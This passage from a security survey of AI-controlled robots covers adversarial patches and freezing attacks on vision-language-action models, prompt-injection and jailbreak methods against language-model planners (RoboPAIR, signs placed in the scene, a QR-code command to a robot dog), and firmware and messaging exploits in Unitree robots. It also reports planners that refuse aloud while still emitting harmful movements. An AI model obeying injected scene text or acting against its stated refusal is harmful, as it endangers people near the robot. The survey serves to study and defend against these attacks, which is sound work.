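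But many errors are not fatal. If the gripper closes beside the cup, the next image shows the miss and the arm can try again. If the robot recovers from nine errors in ten, the chance of a fatal error is 0.1% per step, and the chance of failing the task drops to 18%. Lu and colleagues add that smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for bad decisions on a real robot.

The steps are also not independent, because consecutive images look nearly the same and a patch that fools the policy once will probably fool it again. In an extreme case, a patch might work at every step in 1% of kitchens and never in the rest. The average error rate per step would still be 1%, but only 1% of tasks would fail.

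One mistake can also make another more likely, because a bad movement may leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that a disturbance can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another, depending on the robot's pose, the lighting and the layout of objects. Researchers therefore can't calculate a task failure rate by multiplying per-image success rates, and have to run the whole task to measure it.

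### The first patches against OpenVLA

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on whole robot tasks in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 bins for each number that makes up a movement. An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds if it changes the answer, but shifting OpenVLA's choice to a neighbouring bin may have no visible effect on the arm, because neighbouring bins represent almost the same movement.

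The team therefore designed attacks around the size and direction of the error. One patch pushed selected numbers towards whichever end of their range was farther from the correct value. Another turned the hand away from its intended direction of travel. The third was a targeted patch that pushed selected numbers to a fixed value. The team chose zero, which reduced the arm's movement along the chosen axis.

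They made the patches on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-10, the suite of long and varied tasks. They then tested the patches in the simulator on that version and on three others fine-tuned for different suites, with 500 trials per suite. The largest-error patch, aimed at the three numbers for the hand's position, made every trial fail. The average failure rate was 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Only the LIBERO-10 result is white-box, since the other three involve transfer between closely related models.

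The special design was hardly necessary in that test, because a standard attack that pushed the output away from the right answer caused 99.5% of trials to fail. The design made more difference when the team built patches from real-world recordings and the base OpenVLA model. In the simulator, the largest-error patch still caused every trial to fail, while the standard patch, aimed at the same three numbers, caused 79% to fail. The paper's "Physical" label for this set-up refers to the source of the training images, and no real arm was used.

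A separate experiment used a real arm, a Universal Robots UR10e with one fixed camera. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the largest-error patch had an attack success rate of just over 43%. Elsewhere the paper describes the 43% as a rise in the failure rate. The attack success rate would equal that rise only if the arm never failed without a patch, so it isn't clear how many failures the patch caused. Even if the trials were independent, a rate near 43% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

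Some of the patches closely resembled the joints of a robot arm. Wang, Han and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to rely too much on the arm's appearance because its training images show a narrow range of robots and viewpoints. If they are right, the patch may work as a decoy for the robot's own body, and developers could reduce this fault in the training data by collecting more varied images.

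### Attackers who don't have the robot's model

Lu and colleagues designed a patch using OpenVLA and tested it on models that the attacker had never accessed. Their method pushes the visual encoder's internal numbers, called features, as far as possible from their values for the same scene without a patch, rather than targeting the robot's movement directly. It also draws the model's attention from the objects to the patch. In addition, it makes the patch's features more like those of words such as "put" and "left" and less like those of the current instruction.

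This should transfer if two models represent images in similar ways. Suppose the target's features are roughly a linear function, *A*, of the surrogate's features. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δ*z* and the target's by Δ*g*, then

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon_E,$$

where *σ*_min(*A*) is the smallest factor by which *A* can stretch a vector and *ε_E* limits the part that the linear function misses. A large shift in the surrogate then guarantees some shift in the target.

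The guarantee is weak because *σ*_min can easily be near zero for a large matrix, which makes the right-hand side negative and the inequality uninformative. The linear fit explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, leaving a substantial remainder. A shift in features also may not change the movement much. The mathematics gives a reason to try the attack, but evidence that it works has to come from the trials.

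In those trials, the patch harmed related models much more than an unrelated one. It cut the average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75% when one copy was trained on all four LIBERO suites. With a separate copy for each suite, the rate fell from 97% to 43.5%. π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, fell only from 92% to 86%. With 400 trials in each condition, that small drop is probably real. One of the older patches tested for comparison, made from real-world recordings, left π0 at 93.5%, slightly above its normal rate, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

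All these figures come from the simulator, and a patch made with simulated images caused the three drops. With a patch made from real-world recordings, the OpenVLA-OFT copy trained on all four suites still completed 40.25% of tasks. Larger patches made from real-world recordings were more effective against the separate OpenVLA-OFT copies, whose success rate fell from about 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 61.5% at the standard 5% and 21% at 10%.

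Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a real robot with a patch in view, and all nine attempts failed. They describe the test as qualitative and give no matching count for attempts without the patch. Nine failures in nine independent attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%.

The attacker therefore benefits greatly from knowing which family of models a robot uses. This may not be hard to find out, since many laboratories and companies build on the same few open models. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers universal attacks, continue research on patches that work across scenes and on attackers with limited information.

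*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with partial access. The patch also disrupts the visual features and how well they match the instruction. Like the "model-agnostic" pattern mentioned earlier, it requires access to the target's encoders to design. Such access is plausible where a developer has used a public encoder unchanged, and less so where the developer has retrained it privately.

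In the simulator, this patch caused OpenVLA to fail every trial. OpenVLA-OFT failed 64.8% and π0 failed 46.1%. Both also use a wrist camera, and the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single sticker on the table couldn't reproduce this, because the wrist camera would see it from a changing angle or not at all.

In the later study, a patch of random noise alone raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, so some of the damage evidently came from having any bright square in the image. Wang, Han and colleagues found a much smaller effect from random noise, which may be partly because they placed the patch where it hid neither objects nor the robot.

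The table gives task failure rates in per cent. "Same family" means that the attacker made the patch on another version of OpenVLA.

| Patch | Robot or model attacked | Attacker's access | Failures, no patch | Failures, patch | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | white-box | 46.3 | 100 | simulator |
| Largest error | OpenVLA, three other suites | transfer, same family | 15.9 | 100 | simulator |
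| Largest error | UR10e arm | patch not adapted to the arm | – | just over 43 | laboratory robot |
| Transferable | OpenVLA-OFT, one copy for all suites | transfer, same family | 1.8 | 94.3 | simulator |
| Transferable | OpenVLA-OFT, one copy per suite | transfer, same family | 3.0 | 56.5 | simulator |
| Transferable | π0 | transfer, different family | 8.0 | 14.0 | simulator |
| Transferable | arm, three tasks | transfer | – | 9 of 9 attempts | laboratory robot |
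| Encoder-based | OpenVLA | encoders known | 25.3 | 100 | simulator |
| Encoder-based | OpenVLA-OFT | encoders known | 2.8 | 64.8 | simulator |
| Encoder-based | π0 | encoders known | 14.7 | 46.1 | simulator |

Of these results, the simulated white-box attacks are the strongest evidence that the models have a weakness. The real-robot trials show that patches can cause problems outside a simulator, but they are too few, and too poorly matched with unpatched trials, to show how often this happens.

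### Freezing the arm

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses small changes across the whole image to make a model output "stop" or "do nothing". The attacker knows the model's parameters but not what the user will ask. A change tuned to "pick up the carrot" may not work for "put the bowl on the scale", so the altered image has to work with many instructions.

The method starts with 20 instructions. One part of the program replaces words with synonyms to find wordings that keep the robot moving, and the other adjusts the image until the model stops anyway. Some of the reworded instructions are nonsense (one asks for a bowl on "the see cable car"), but they make the image work with a wider range of requests.

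With changes of at most 4/255, the attack succeeded on 95.4% of images for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0, an average of 76.2%. An attack tuned to one instruction reached only 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5%. Most of the improvement came from using many instructions, since 20 varied instructions without the synonym search already gave 93.4%, 70.1% and 49.1%. Success also depended heavily on the size of the change, rising on SpatialVLA from almost zero at 1/255 to an average of over 95% at 8/255.

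These are percentages of images from the LIBERO benchmarks, so they can't go in the table of task failures, and no real robot was tested. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that freezing should last because a motionless robot keeps seeing the same thing, whereas a wrong movement changes the camera's view and soon makes the alteration ineffective. This is reasonable for a change tailored to one image, but it applies less to patches, which attackers optimise to survive changes of view and which caused failures throughout the long tasks described above.

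The numbers don't reflect how hard the attack is to deliver. An attacker who can alter every pixel has probably already broken into the camera, the network or the computer, which makes this a platform attack under the rule used here. The same attacker could freeze the robot more simply by cutting off its images, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong with the adversarial version.

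A frozen arm can also look like one that has finished its work or is waiting for an instruction. A safety layer that checks speed and force would not detect a violation. A timer that raised an alarm when a task made no progress would detect the freeze, but someone would still have to retrieve whatever was in the gripper.

### Adversarial training

An attacker who knows about a defence can design the attack around it. A defence may therefore stop attacks designed without knowledge of it and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. If it fails even against attacks designed without that knowledge, that is strong evidence against the defence.

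Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to respond correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,a}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta),\, a\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. It has to be solved repeatedly as the weights change, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. Lu and colleagues consider such training practically prohibitive for large VLA models and warn that it can also substantially reduce normal performance.

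Xu, Koh and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder to reduce the computation needed. They trained it to produce the same features for a patched image as the original encoder produced for the clean one, and to leave the features of clean images almost unchanged. The next table shows failure rates in the simulator, in per cent.

| Patch in view | Original encoder, average | Retrained encoder, average | Retrained encoder, LIBERO-10 |
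|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.3 | 26.8 | 49.0 |
| random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 | 50.2 |
| encoder-based patch | 100 | 65.8 | 91.2 |
| largest-error patch | 97.4 | 78.3 | 97.4 |
| changed-direction patch | 97.4 | 61.4 | 86.7 |

The retraining removed almost all of the effect of random patches and lowered performance in normal use by about 1.5 percentage points. It was much less effective against crafted patches. Under the attack it had trained against, the robot still failed about two thirds of its tasks, and over nine tenths on LIBERO-10.

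The older largest-error patch was more effective against the retrained model, so an attacker wouldn't need a new method to do better. The main text doesn't make clear whether the team designed the test patches against the original encoder or the retrained one. If it was the original, an attacker who repeated the optimisation on the retrained encoder might raise the failure rates further. The defence is promising for weakening low-effort attacks, but the results don't support relying on it against a well-informed attacker.

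### Cleaning the image

Input purification is meant to remove the adversarial change before the image reaches the model, for example by compressing, blurring or redrawing the image. Compression discards fine detail, so it might remove a change of two brightness levels. It is less suited to removing a patch, whose large, bold shapes survive compression as well as ordinary objects do.

Wang, Han and colleagues tested their patches against four existing defences, and the patches got past most of them. They had not designed the patches to defeat those defences, so the failures are strong evidence against the defences.

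Even when a purification program seems to work, an attacker who knows about it can include it in the optimisation and search for a patch that remains effective after purification. If the program blocks the calculation of gradients, the attacker can often substitute an approximation. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods against nine recently published defences of several kinds for image classifiers. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients hard to use, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly.

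Defenses that detect suspected adversarial patches and mask them in the camera image create an additional problem for robots. They may mistake a brightly patterned oven glove for a patch and mask it, which could hide a person's hand from the robot.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The proof holds however much the attacker knows, so this is the only one of these defences guaranteed to withstand an informed attacker within that limit. In the linear example, no change within 2/255 can move the score by more than 0.78, so if the score is 0.9, the gripper stays closed.

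For large networks such bounds are hard to calculate. Random smoothing, mentioned earlier as a failed defence against a backdoor, can provide one for adversarial examples. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p* under noise of standard deviation *σ*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that it can't change as long as the alteration's total length, the square root of the sum of its squares, is below

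$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, *R* is 0.58.

That is too small for the attacks in this section. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an OpenVLA image by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range has a length of 43. Adding more noise can increase *R*, but it also makes the cup harder to see. Running many noisy copies of each image through a model with billions of weights may also be too slow for controlling a moving arm.

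Researchers have developed other certificates specifically for patch attacks on image classifiers. Some of these methods mask parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and compare the classifier's predictions. On a robot, the mask that hides the patch might also hide an object the robot needs to see, such as a cup. None of the four VLA attack studies reports any certificate.

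A certificate for one image would also leave most of a task unprotected. If each image independently had a 99% chance of having a valid certificate, a 200-step task would have an 87% chance of including at least one image without one. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore list certificates for whole trajectories, rather than single images, among the field's open problems.

A robot can also use information that a patch can't alter. Wang, Han and colleagues suggest using the arm's known structure to work out where its joints really are. A program could then discount anything that looked like an arm in an impossible place. They haven't tested the idea, and it might not stop the patch that Lu and colleagues developed, which doesn't imitate a robot arm.

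## Algorithms: prompt injection and jailbreaks of language-controlled robots

Attackers can also mislead a robot through the meaning of ordinary words, unlike pixel-level attacks on VLA models, which exploit patterns that mean nothing to people. Many robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a request such as "tidy the table" into steps for other software to execute. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a current planner that processes continuous video and calls functions defined by the robot's builder.

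### Orders and information in one stream

Before the planner produces a plan, the robot's software assembles its input:

$$\text{plan} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid [\,s;\ u;\ d\,])$$

Here *s* is the builder's standing rules, *u* is the user's request and *d* is what the robot has observed, including camera images and overheard speech. The square brackets mean that the software joins all three into one sequence. A photographed label therefore ends up in the same sequence as the owner's request. The model computes the plan from the whole sequence, and no part of it is reserved for the owner.

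Older software mostly avoids this problem. A route-finding program takes a destination and a map as separate inputs, and nothing drawn on the map can change the destination. A language model learns in training to treat some text as requests and some as descriptions, but nothing in the computer enforces the difference. Software agents have the same weakness. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI security tools by hiding instructions in replies from a server the tools were examining, and all 14 variants of the attack worked.

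Robots can't simply ignore the text they see. People want a robot to handle a box marked "fragile" gently, and an owner may ask it to follow the cooking instructions on a packet.

### Who speaks, and whom the robot should obey

The attacks differ in who supplies the words and whether the robot should take orders from that person.

| Attack | Who supplies the words | How they reach the planner | Should the robot obey this person? |
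|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | someone talking or typing to the robot | as a request | possibly, but not when the order breaks its rules |
| Prompt injection | someone who need not talk to the robot at all | inside a manual, web page or message | no |
| Injection through the scene | someone who can leave or show an object near the robot | on a sign, label or screen that the camera reads | no |

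Instructions placed in a robot's surroundings, such as on a sign, are a form of prompt injection. An injected order can be harmless in itself, such as an order to take a parcel to a different door, so a filter that checks only for dangerous requests would let it through. A sign can be both an injection and a jailbreak if it contains an order that the robot should refuse from anyone. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, call this an indirect environmental jailbreak.

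### Refusing in words, obeying in action

A planner often returns both a reply for the person and a list of functions for the robot to run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *BadRobot* that the two can contradict each other. In one exchange, GPT-3.5-turbo apologised and declined a violent request in its reply, but its function list still contained the violent movement. They observed that models are much better at refusing in conversation than at keeping harmful steps out of code-like output.

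Their definition of a robust robot makes the gap easy to see. Let *S_L* be 1 if the robot's language is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let *S_A* be the same for its actions. The robot has to satisfy

$$S_L \cdot S_A = 1$$

for every input. A chatbot test measures only *S_L*, so a robot that refuses aloud and moves anyway would pass it. The opposite failure also occurs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried existing chatbot jailbreaks on robot planners and found that most failed, while the few that worked typically produced nasty text without any movement. Results from chatbots can therefore overstate or understate the danger from a robot. Their definition counts either failure as a jailbreak, but *S_A* matters more to someone standing next to the arm.

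A builder could close part of this gap by making the planner fill in a separate yes-or-no field for refusal. An ordinary program would then delete the function list whenever that field indicated a refusal. This would help only when the model identified the request as harmful.

### Harmless words in a dangerous setting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a model planning a robot's actions could refuse an order that named the harm it would cause but accept one that described only the movements leading to that harm. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to infer what its actions will cause.

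An order can also become dangerous because of something that happened earlier. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is fine unless the robot put someone's medication in the box a few steps before. A filter that checks only the order's wording could not catch this, because the wording is the same whether or not the box contains medication.

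### The first jailbreaks of physical robots

*BadRobot* and a second 2024 study showed that jailbreaks could make robots move. For *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests and assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model and could only speak to the robot. They tested several planning systems in simulators and jailbroke a real robot arm in a laboratory.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for a jailbreak. One language model writes a request, and the robot's planner responds. A second model scores the response from one to ten for harmfulness, and a third scores whether the robot could run it. The first model then uses the scores to write a better request. RoboPAIR includes the third model because an earlier program for chatbots often produced plans that called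 functions the robot didn't have.

The team tested three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, an open-source driving model, and asked it for dangerous driving plans based on seven short video clips. They had partial access to the Jackal, a wheeled research robot that used a GPT-4o planner in these tests. The third system was the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog whose GPT-3.5 planner they could reach only through voice queries. The systems refused most direct requests for harmful actions, but RoboPAIR reached a 100% attack success rate on all three.

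RoboPAIR reached 100% with up to ten rounds to find a request that worked. If each round had an independent 37% chance of success, ten rounds would succeed 99% of the time, but locking the robot after three refusals would reduce this to 75%. Real rounds aren't independent, because each builds on the last. Seven clips are also too few to show that Dolphins would fail nearly every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models, so the 100% is weak evidence of how often current planners would fail.

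RoboPAIR's attack on the Go2 needed only voice queries and at most ten rounds, although it started with a list of the robot's functions. The claim in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) that such methods need a lot of computation and significant access to the target is therefore too strong for the Go2. Much simpler attacks can also work. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher describes robots that rejected plainly malicious orders but complied once the team presented the request as fiction.

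### Signs that work as orders

Li, Kang and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can't speak to the robot, touch it or see inside its model but can put text on a wall or furniture. Their program examines the scene, generates short candidate texts, improves them using a substitute model and suggests where to place them. The texts have to be short to fit on a wall, and many earlier jailbreaks are too long.

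In simulated tests covering 3,957 combinations of task and scene, the attack compromised all six vision-language models tested. It succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 59% against GPT-4o. The *BadRobot* method that avoids naming the harm succeeded 30% of the time on the same benchmark.

By the paper's formal definition, the robot has no instruction from its user when the harmful text appears. The success rates therefore mainly show that an idle robot may obey text on a wall. They are weaker evidence that such text can override a different instruction the user has just given.

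CHAI, an attack developed by a team that includes researchers at UC Santa Cruz, competes with a task the robot already has. A program first searches systematically for effective wording for a sign, according to the paper's summary, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026). It then adjusts the sign's colour, lettering and position, because the planners often ignored plain signs, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. This second stage resembles designing an adversarial patch, except that the result is still readable.

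In a simulated emergency, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. With a sign on the crowded roof, it chose that roof 68.1% of the time, and 92% of the time in a closed-loop simulator. Signs also misled a driving model called DriveLM 81.8% of the time. In one case, the model changed from braking to turning across a crossing that people were using. The model can still recognise the pedestrians, so better object detection would not fix the problem. The attack also worked on a small robotic car in a university building, under different lighting.

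The roof sign is hard to place in one of the five groups because it contained a false claim about the roof and no order. A false claim is a data attack if nothing contradicts it, as with the sign on the office lift. Here the camera also showed the people on the roof, and a better planner would have rejected the claim, so the roof sign is an algorithm attack.

### The Black Hat demonstration

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated what it calls kinetic prompt injection. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team used a Unitree Go2 with two recent Google planners, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The team reached the planner only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing the firmware.

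In one test, phrases spoken near the robot entered the planner's context and could make its behaviour more aggressive. In another, the team showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed markedly. A QR code is a troublesome way to deliver an instruction because passers-by can't read it.

BT6 sorts the failures into three classes. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or safety rules. In the second, context created by the attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, earlier context leads the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands, which could include a spoken order to stop. An emergency stop therefore needs a route to the motors that bypasses the planner.

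The demonstration matters because it used a commercially available product and much newer planners than the 2024 studies. However, Antipov does not report the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that the attack can happen but not how often. Repeated trials are important because language models can respond differently to the same input. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, ran 100 trials of each variant across five language models when testing injections through the sensors of a ROS 2 robot system.

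| Target | Attacker's route | Attack success rate | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | requests, full access | 100% | recorded video |
| Jackal | requests, partial access | 100% | laboratory robot |
| Go2 with GPT-3.5 | voice queries | 100% | product |
| Qwen3-VL | text in the scene | 75% | simulator |
| GPT-4o | text in the scene | 59% | simulator |
| Drone choosing a roof | sign | 68.1%, or 92% in closed loop | simulator |
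| DriveLM | sign | 81.8% | driving model, no car |
| Go2 with Gemini Robotics-ER | speech, QR code | – | product |

### Marking where instructions come from

One defence labels each part of the planner's input with its source and trains the model to follow instructions only from the owner. This should prevent some accidental confusion between sources. But the labels are also input, and the model can still give too much weight to the wrong part. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* claims there is broad consensus that prompt injection has no reliable fix. Kaspersky sells security products and was writing about a software assistant, but the claim is consistent with how prompt injection works.

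Labels also have to be correct. A microphone picks up the owner, a visitor and a television on the same channel, so the robot would have to identify the speaker before it could label the speech. Even a correct label doesn't determine what the robot should do when its owner tells it to follow the instructions on a packet that someone has tampered with.

A stricter design would keep scene text away from the planner. A separate program would pass on only each object's position and its name from a fixed list, so an attacker's sentence could not reach the planner. But the robot would also be unable to read medicine labels.

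### Checking the plan

A checker can examine the robot's plan instead of the words that led to it. For example, an ordinary program might reject any plan that brings a blade near a person. No prompt can change the program's rules, but they cover only the dangers its writers foresaw, and the program needs accurate information about where the person is.

A second language model can judge situations that no rule covers. PROTEA, a checker from Binghamton University, reviews each step of the plan against the earlier steps, so it could detect that the box contains the medication. One of its developers told Popular Science that it was "reasonably accurate". However, if a person had put the medication in the box before the robot started, the earlier steps would not show this. A checker that reads the same camera images as the planner may also be misled by the same sign.

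Li, Kang and colleagues tested two existing defences against attacks that use text placed in the scene. The attack still succeeded 52% of the time with Qwen3Guard and 65% with SAP. Neither defence would be adequate alone on a robot that handles knives.

An owner might also soon switch off a checker that kept stopping safe steps.

### Limiting what the planner can call

In *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise builders of software agents to assume that attackers can control the language model and to be very careful about which tools it can use. This advice also suits robots. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the planner for a four-legged robot could only move between locations, take pictures, and identify, grasp and place objects. It had no function for running arbitrary programs. That restriction matters because a jailbreak of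 a humanoid's language agent can be the start of a remote takeover, as Qu describes in *Skynet Starter Kit*.

The Go2 has functions that a builder should leave off the list of those the planner can call. According to Antipov, BT6 found a built-in skill for attacking people in its firmware, as well as a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. If the planner can't call these functions, an attacker can't persuade it to use them. The software that receives the calls has to enforce this limit, because an instruction not to use a function is just text that the model may ignore.

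A robot limited to a short list of functions can still cause harm in many ways. An arm that can only grasp and place objects can put medication in the bin, and a drone can use its landing function to land on the wrong roof. Restricting the functions' arguments helps more, for example by allowing the arm to place objects only on the table, but each restriction also rules out something the owner might want.

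These limits would not stop an attacker who only wants the robot to do nothing. In the other half of their study, Li, Kang and colleagues used text in the scene to make planners reject legitimate tasks. Planning success fell by 76.67% for Qwen3-VL and 56.60% for GPT-4o. A planner trained to refuse more readily might be easier to stop this way.

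## Platforms: malware and takeover of the robot's computers

A planner's limits and a policy's weights are files on a computer, so an attacker who controls the computer can change them. Gaining that control usually requires no knowledge of machine learning. Most of the flaws below were familiar from office computers and home routers long before robots used learned models.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and malware

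A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's designers meant to prevent. An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and malware is malicious software that the attacker may run once inside. Researchers refer to publicly known vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers in an international catalogue.

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Ransomware makes a machine or its data unusable until the owner pays. The *Cybersecurity AI* study of consumer robots, published in March 2026, describes Akerbeltz, a 2020 demonstration that targeted arms made by Universal Robots, as the first documented ransomware for industrial robots. A factory with good backups can restore its files, but the production line still stops while an arm is locked.

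The backdoors in earlier sections were model backdoors, hidden in a policy's weights. A software backdoor is a hidden way into the computer, such as a secret account or an undocumented remote connection. Reading the code or watching the network traffic can reveal a software backdoor, but would not reveal a model backdoor.

It can be hard to tell a software backdoor from a careless mistake. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported on a remote-access service in an older robot from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. The chair of a US congressional committee called the backdoor intentional. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's connection service, and that its newer robots were unaffected. Whatever the intent, anyone with the key could change programs on a customer's robot.

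### What root access changes

Root access is unrestricted control of a computer's operating system. In normal operation the motors receive the action $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell)$, which the policy computes from its observations and the instruction. An attacker with root can replace it with any of

$$\pi_\theta(o'_t, \ell), \qquad \pi_{\theta'}(o_t, \ell), \qquad a'_t.$$

An attacker can feed false observations to the original model, leave the observations intact but change the model's weights, or bypass the model and send commands directly to the motors.

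A robust model does not protect against an attacker who has root access to the robot's computer. A certified bound, for example, covers only small changes to an image, but this attacker can replace the whole image or the model itself. Adversarial training and a well-behaved planner fail for the same reason.

An attacker who wants the robot's arm to swing can most simply send it commands directly. Feeding the robot false observations hides the attack better, because a recording of an empty room can fool both the model and an operator watching the video. Changes to the model's weights can keep affecting the robot after the attacker has disconnected, and an investigator might mistake the result for poisoned training data. The attacker can also delete the logs that would show which of the two happened.

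Olivier Laflamme, the security researcher behind several of the Unitree findings below, described similar possibilities after getting root access to a G1 humanoid. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes him as saying that an attacker with this access could replace the onboard vision models, tamper with movement and disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. He doesn't claim to have done all of these himself.

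When malware or an attacker takes over a robot's main computer, only protections outside that computer still work. Examples include a speed limit in a separate motor controller that the main computer can't rewrite, and a switch that physically cuts the power.

### Ways into the robot

A new robot needs the owner's Wi-Fi password, which the owner usually sends from a phone over Bluetooth. The robot must therefore accept messages from a phone it has never connected to. A careful design would require the owner to press a button on the robot or type in a code printed on its body. Without such a step, anyone within Bluetooth range can begin the setup. The window-cleaning robot in the consumer-robot study accepted commands without either check, at distances of up to about 70 metres according to its radio module's datasheet.

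An attacker who alters a robot's firmware can gain more permanent control. A robot should install an update only if a digital signature proves that it came from the robot's maker. The maker signs the update with a private key that it keeps secret, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that cannot be used for signing. Some makers use weaker checks. The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton in the same study, protected its updates with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one.

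Encrypting updates is no substitute for signing them either. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes Unitree updates encrypted with key material that an attacker can obtain. An attacker with the key can decrypt an update, alter it and encrypt it again, and the robot will accept the result. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026. At the time, there was no publicly documented way to deliver an altered update to someone else's robot, so an attacker would have to combine this flaw with another.

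A robot's programs exchange messages, which ROS 2 normally sends through DDS, a messaging standard that Unitree's robots also use. DDS has optional security features, which ROS 2 leaves off by default. When a builder turns them on, each program gets a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the topics it may publish or read, and DDS can encrypt the messages. A program without permission to publish joint targets then can't move the arm. The consumer-robot study cites research from 2022 that found architectural vulnerabilities in SROS2, the set of tools that manages these certificates.

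Many robots run without these protections. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes an attack on the Unitree Go2, which can run small programs that users write. Firmware version 1.1.7 accepted such programs over DDS without authentication and ran them as root. Laflamme and a colleague linked a malicious program to a button on the robot's handheld controller. The link survives a restart, according to *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026), the entry in the US vulnerability database. A second attack, against version 1.1.11, put the malicious program into the companion phone app's stored data.

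The last computers before the motors are the motor controllers. On the exoskeleton, a main board sends commands to two of them over a CAN bus, a simple network common in cars. Basic CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so the controllers act on commands from any device that can put a message on the bus. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, published in 2017 by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, showed how much harm an attacker in this position can do. They worked on a real ABB factory arm in a laboratory. An industrial robot, they wrote, must sense accurately, carry out its program correctly and keep its operators safe, and by exploiting software flaws they could violate all three requirements. An intruder could change the control settings so that the arm moved slightly inaccurately, or make the operator's display show a false state. The arm had no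 learned model, so adding one to such a machine would leave these attacks just as effective.

### The Unitree record

Researchers have published more about the security of Unitree's robots than about most others, partly because the robots are cheap enough for laboratories to buy. They have therefore found many flaws, but a maker whose robots nobody had examined would have no flaws on record. All the robots in the table are commercial products that researchers tested.

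| Case | Robots | Class of flaw | What it gave the researchers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | shared keys, unchecked input | root over Bluetooth | Unitree announced that it had fixed most flaws |
| G1 audit, September 2025 | G1 | shared keys, unencrypted messages | partly decrypted settings, a record of the data sent out | – |
| Go2 messages, February 2026 | Go2 | no authentication | root from the local network | – |
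| Update files, February 2026 | all models then on sale | keys open to attackers | ability to alter updates | maker not told before publication |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | G1 EDU | missing checks, memory error | root from the local network or over Bluetooth | cloud fixed, firmware fix unverified |

#### Shared keys and unchecked input

UniPwn combined two mistakes. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the robots encrypted their Bluetooth setup messages with the same key in every unit, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could communicate with all the others. The robots also inserted the network name and password from the setup message into a system command without checking them, which let a specially written password run as a command with root access. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* confirms the second mistake for the Go2, G1, H1 and B2.

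This confusion of information with instructions also makes prompt injection possible. In ordinary software, however, there is a dependable fix, because a programmer can pass the password to the operating system as data that the system never runs.

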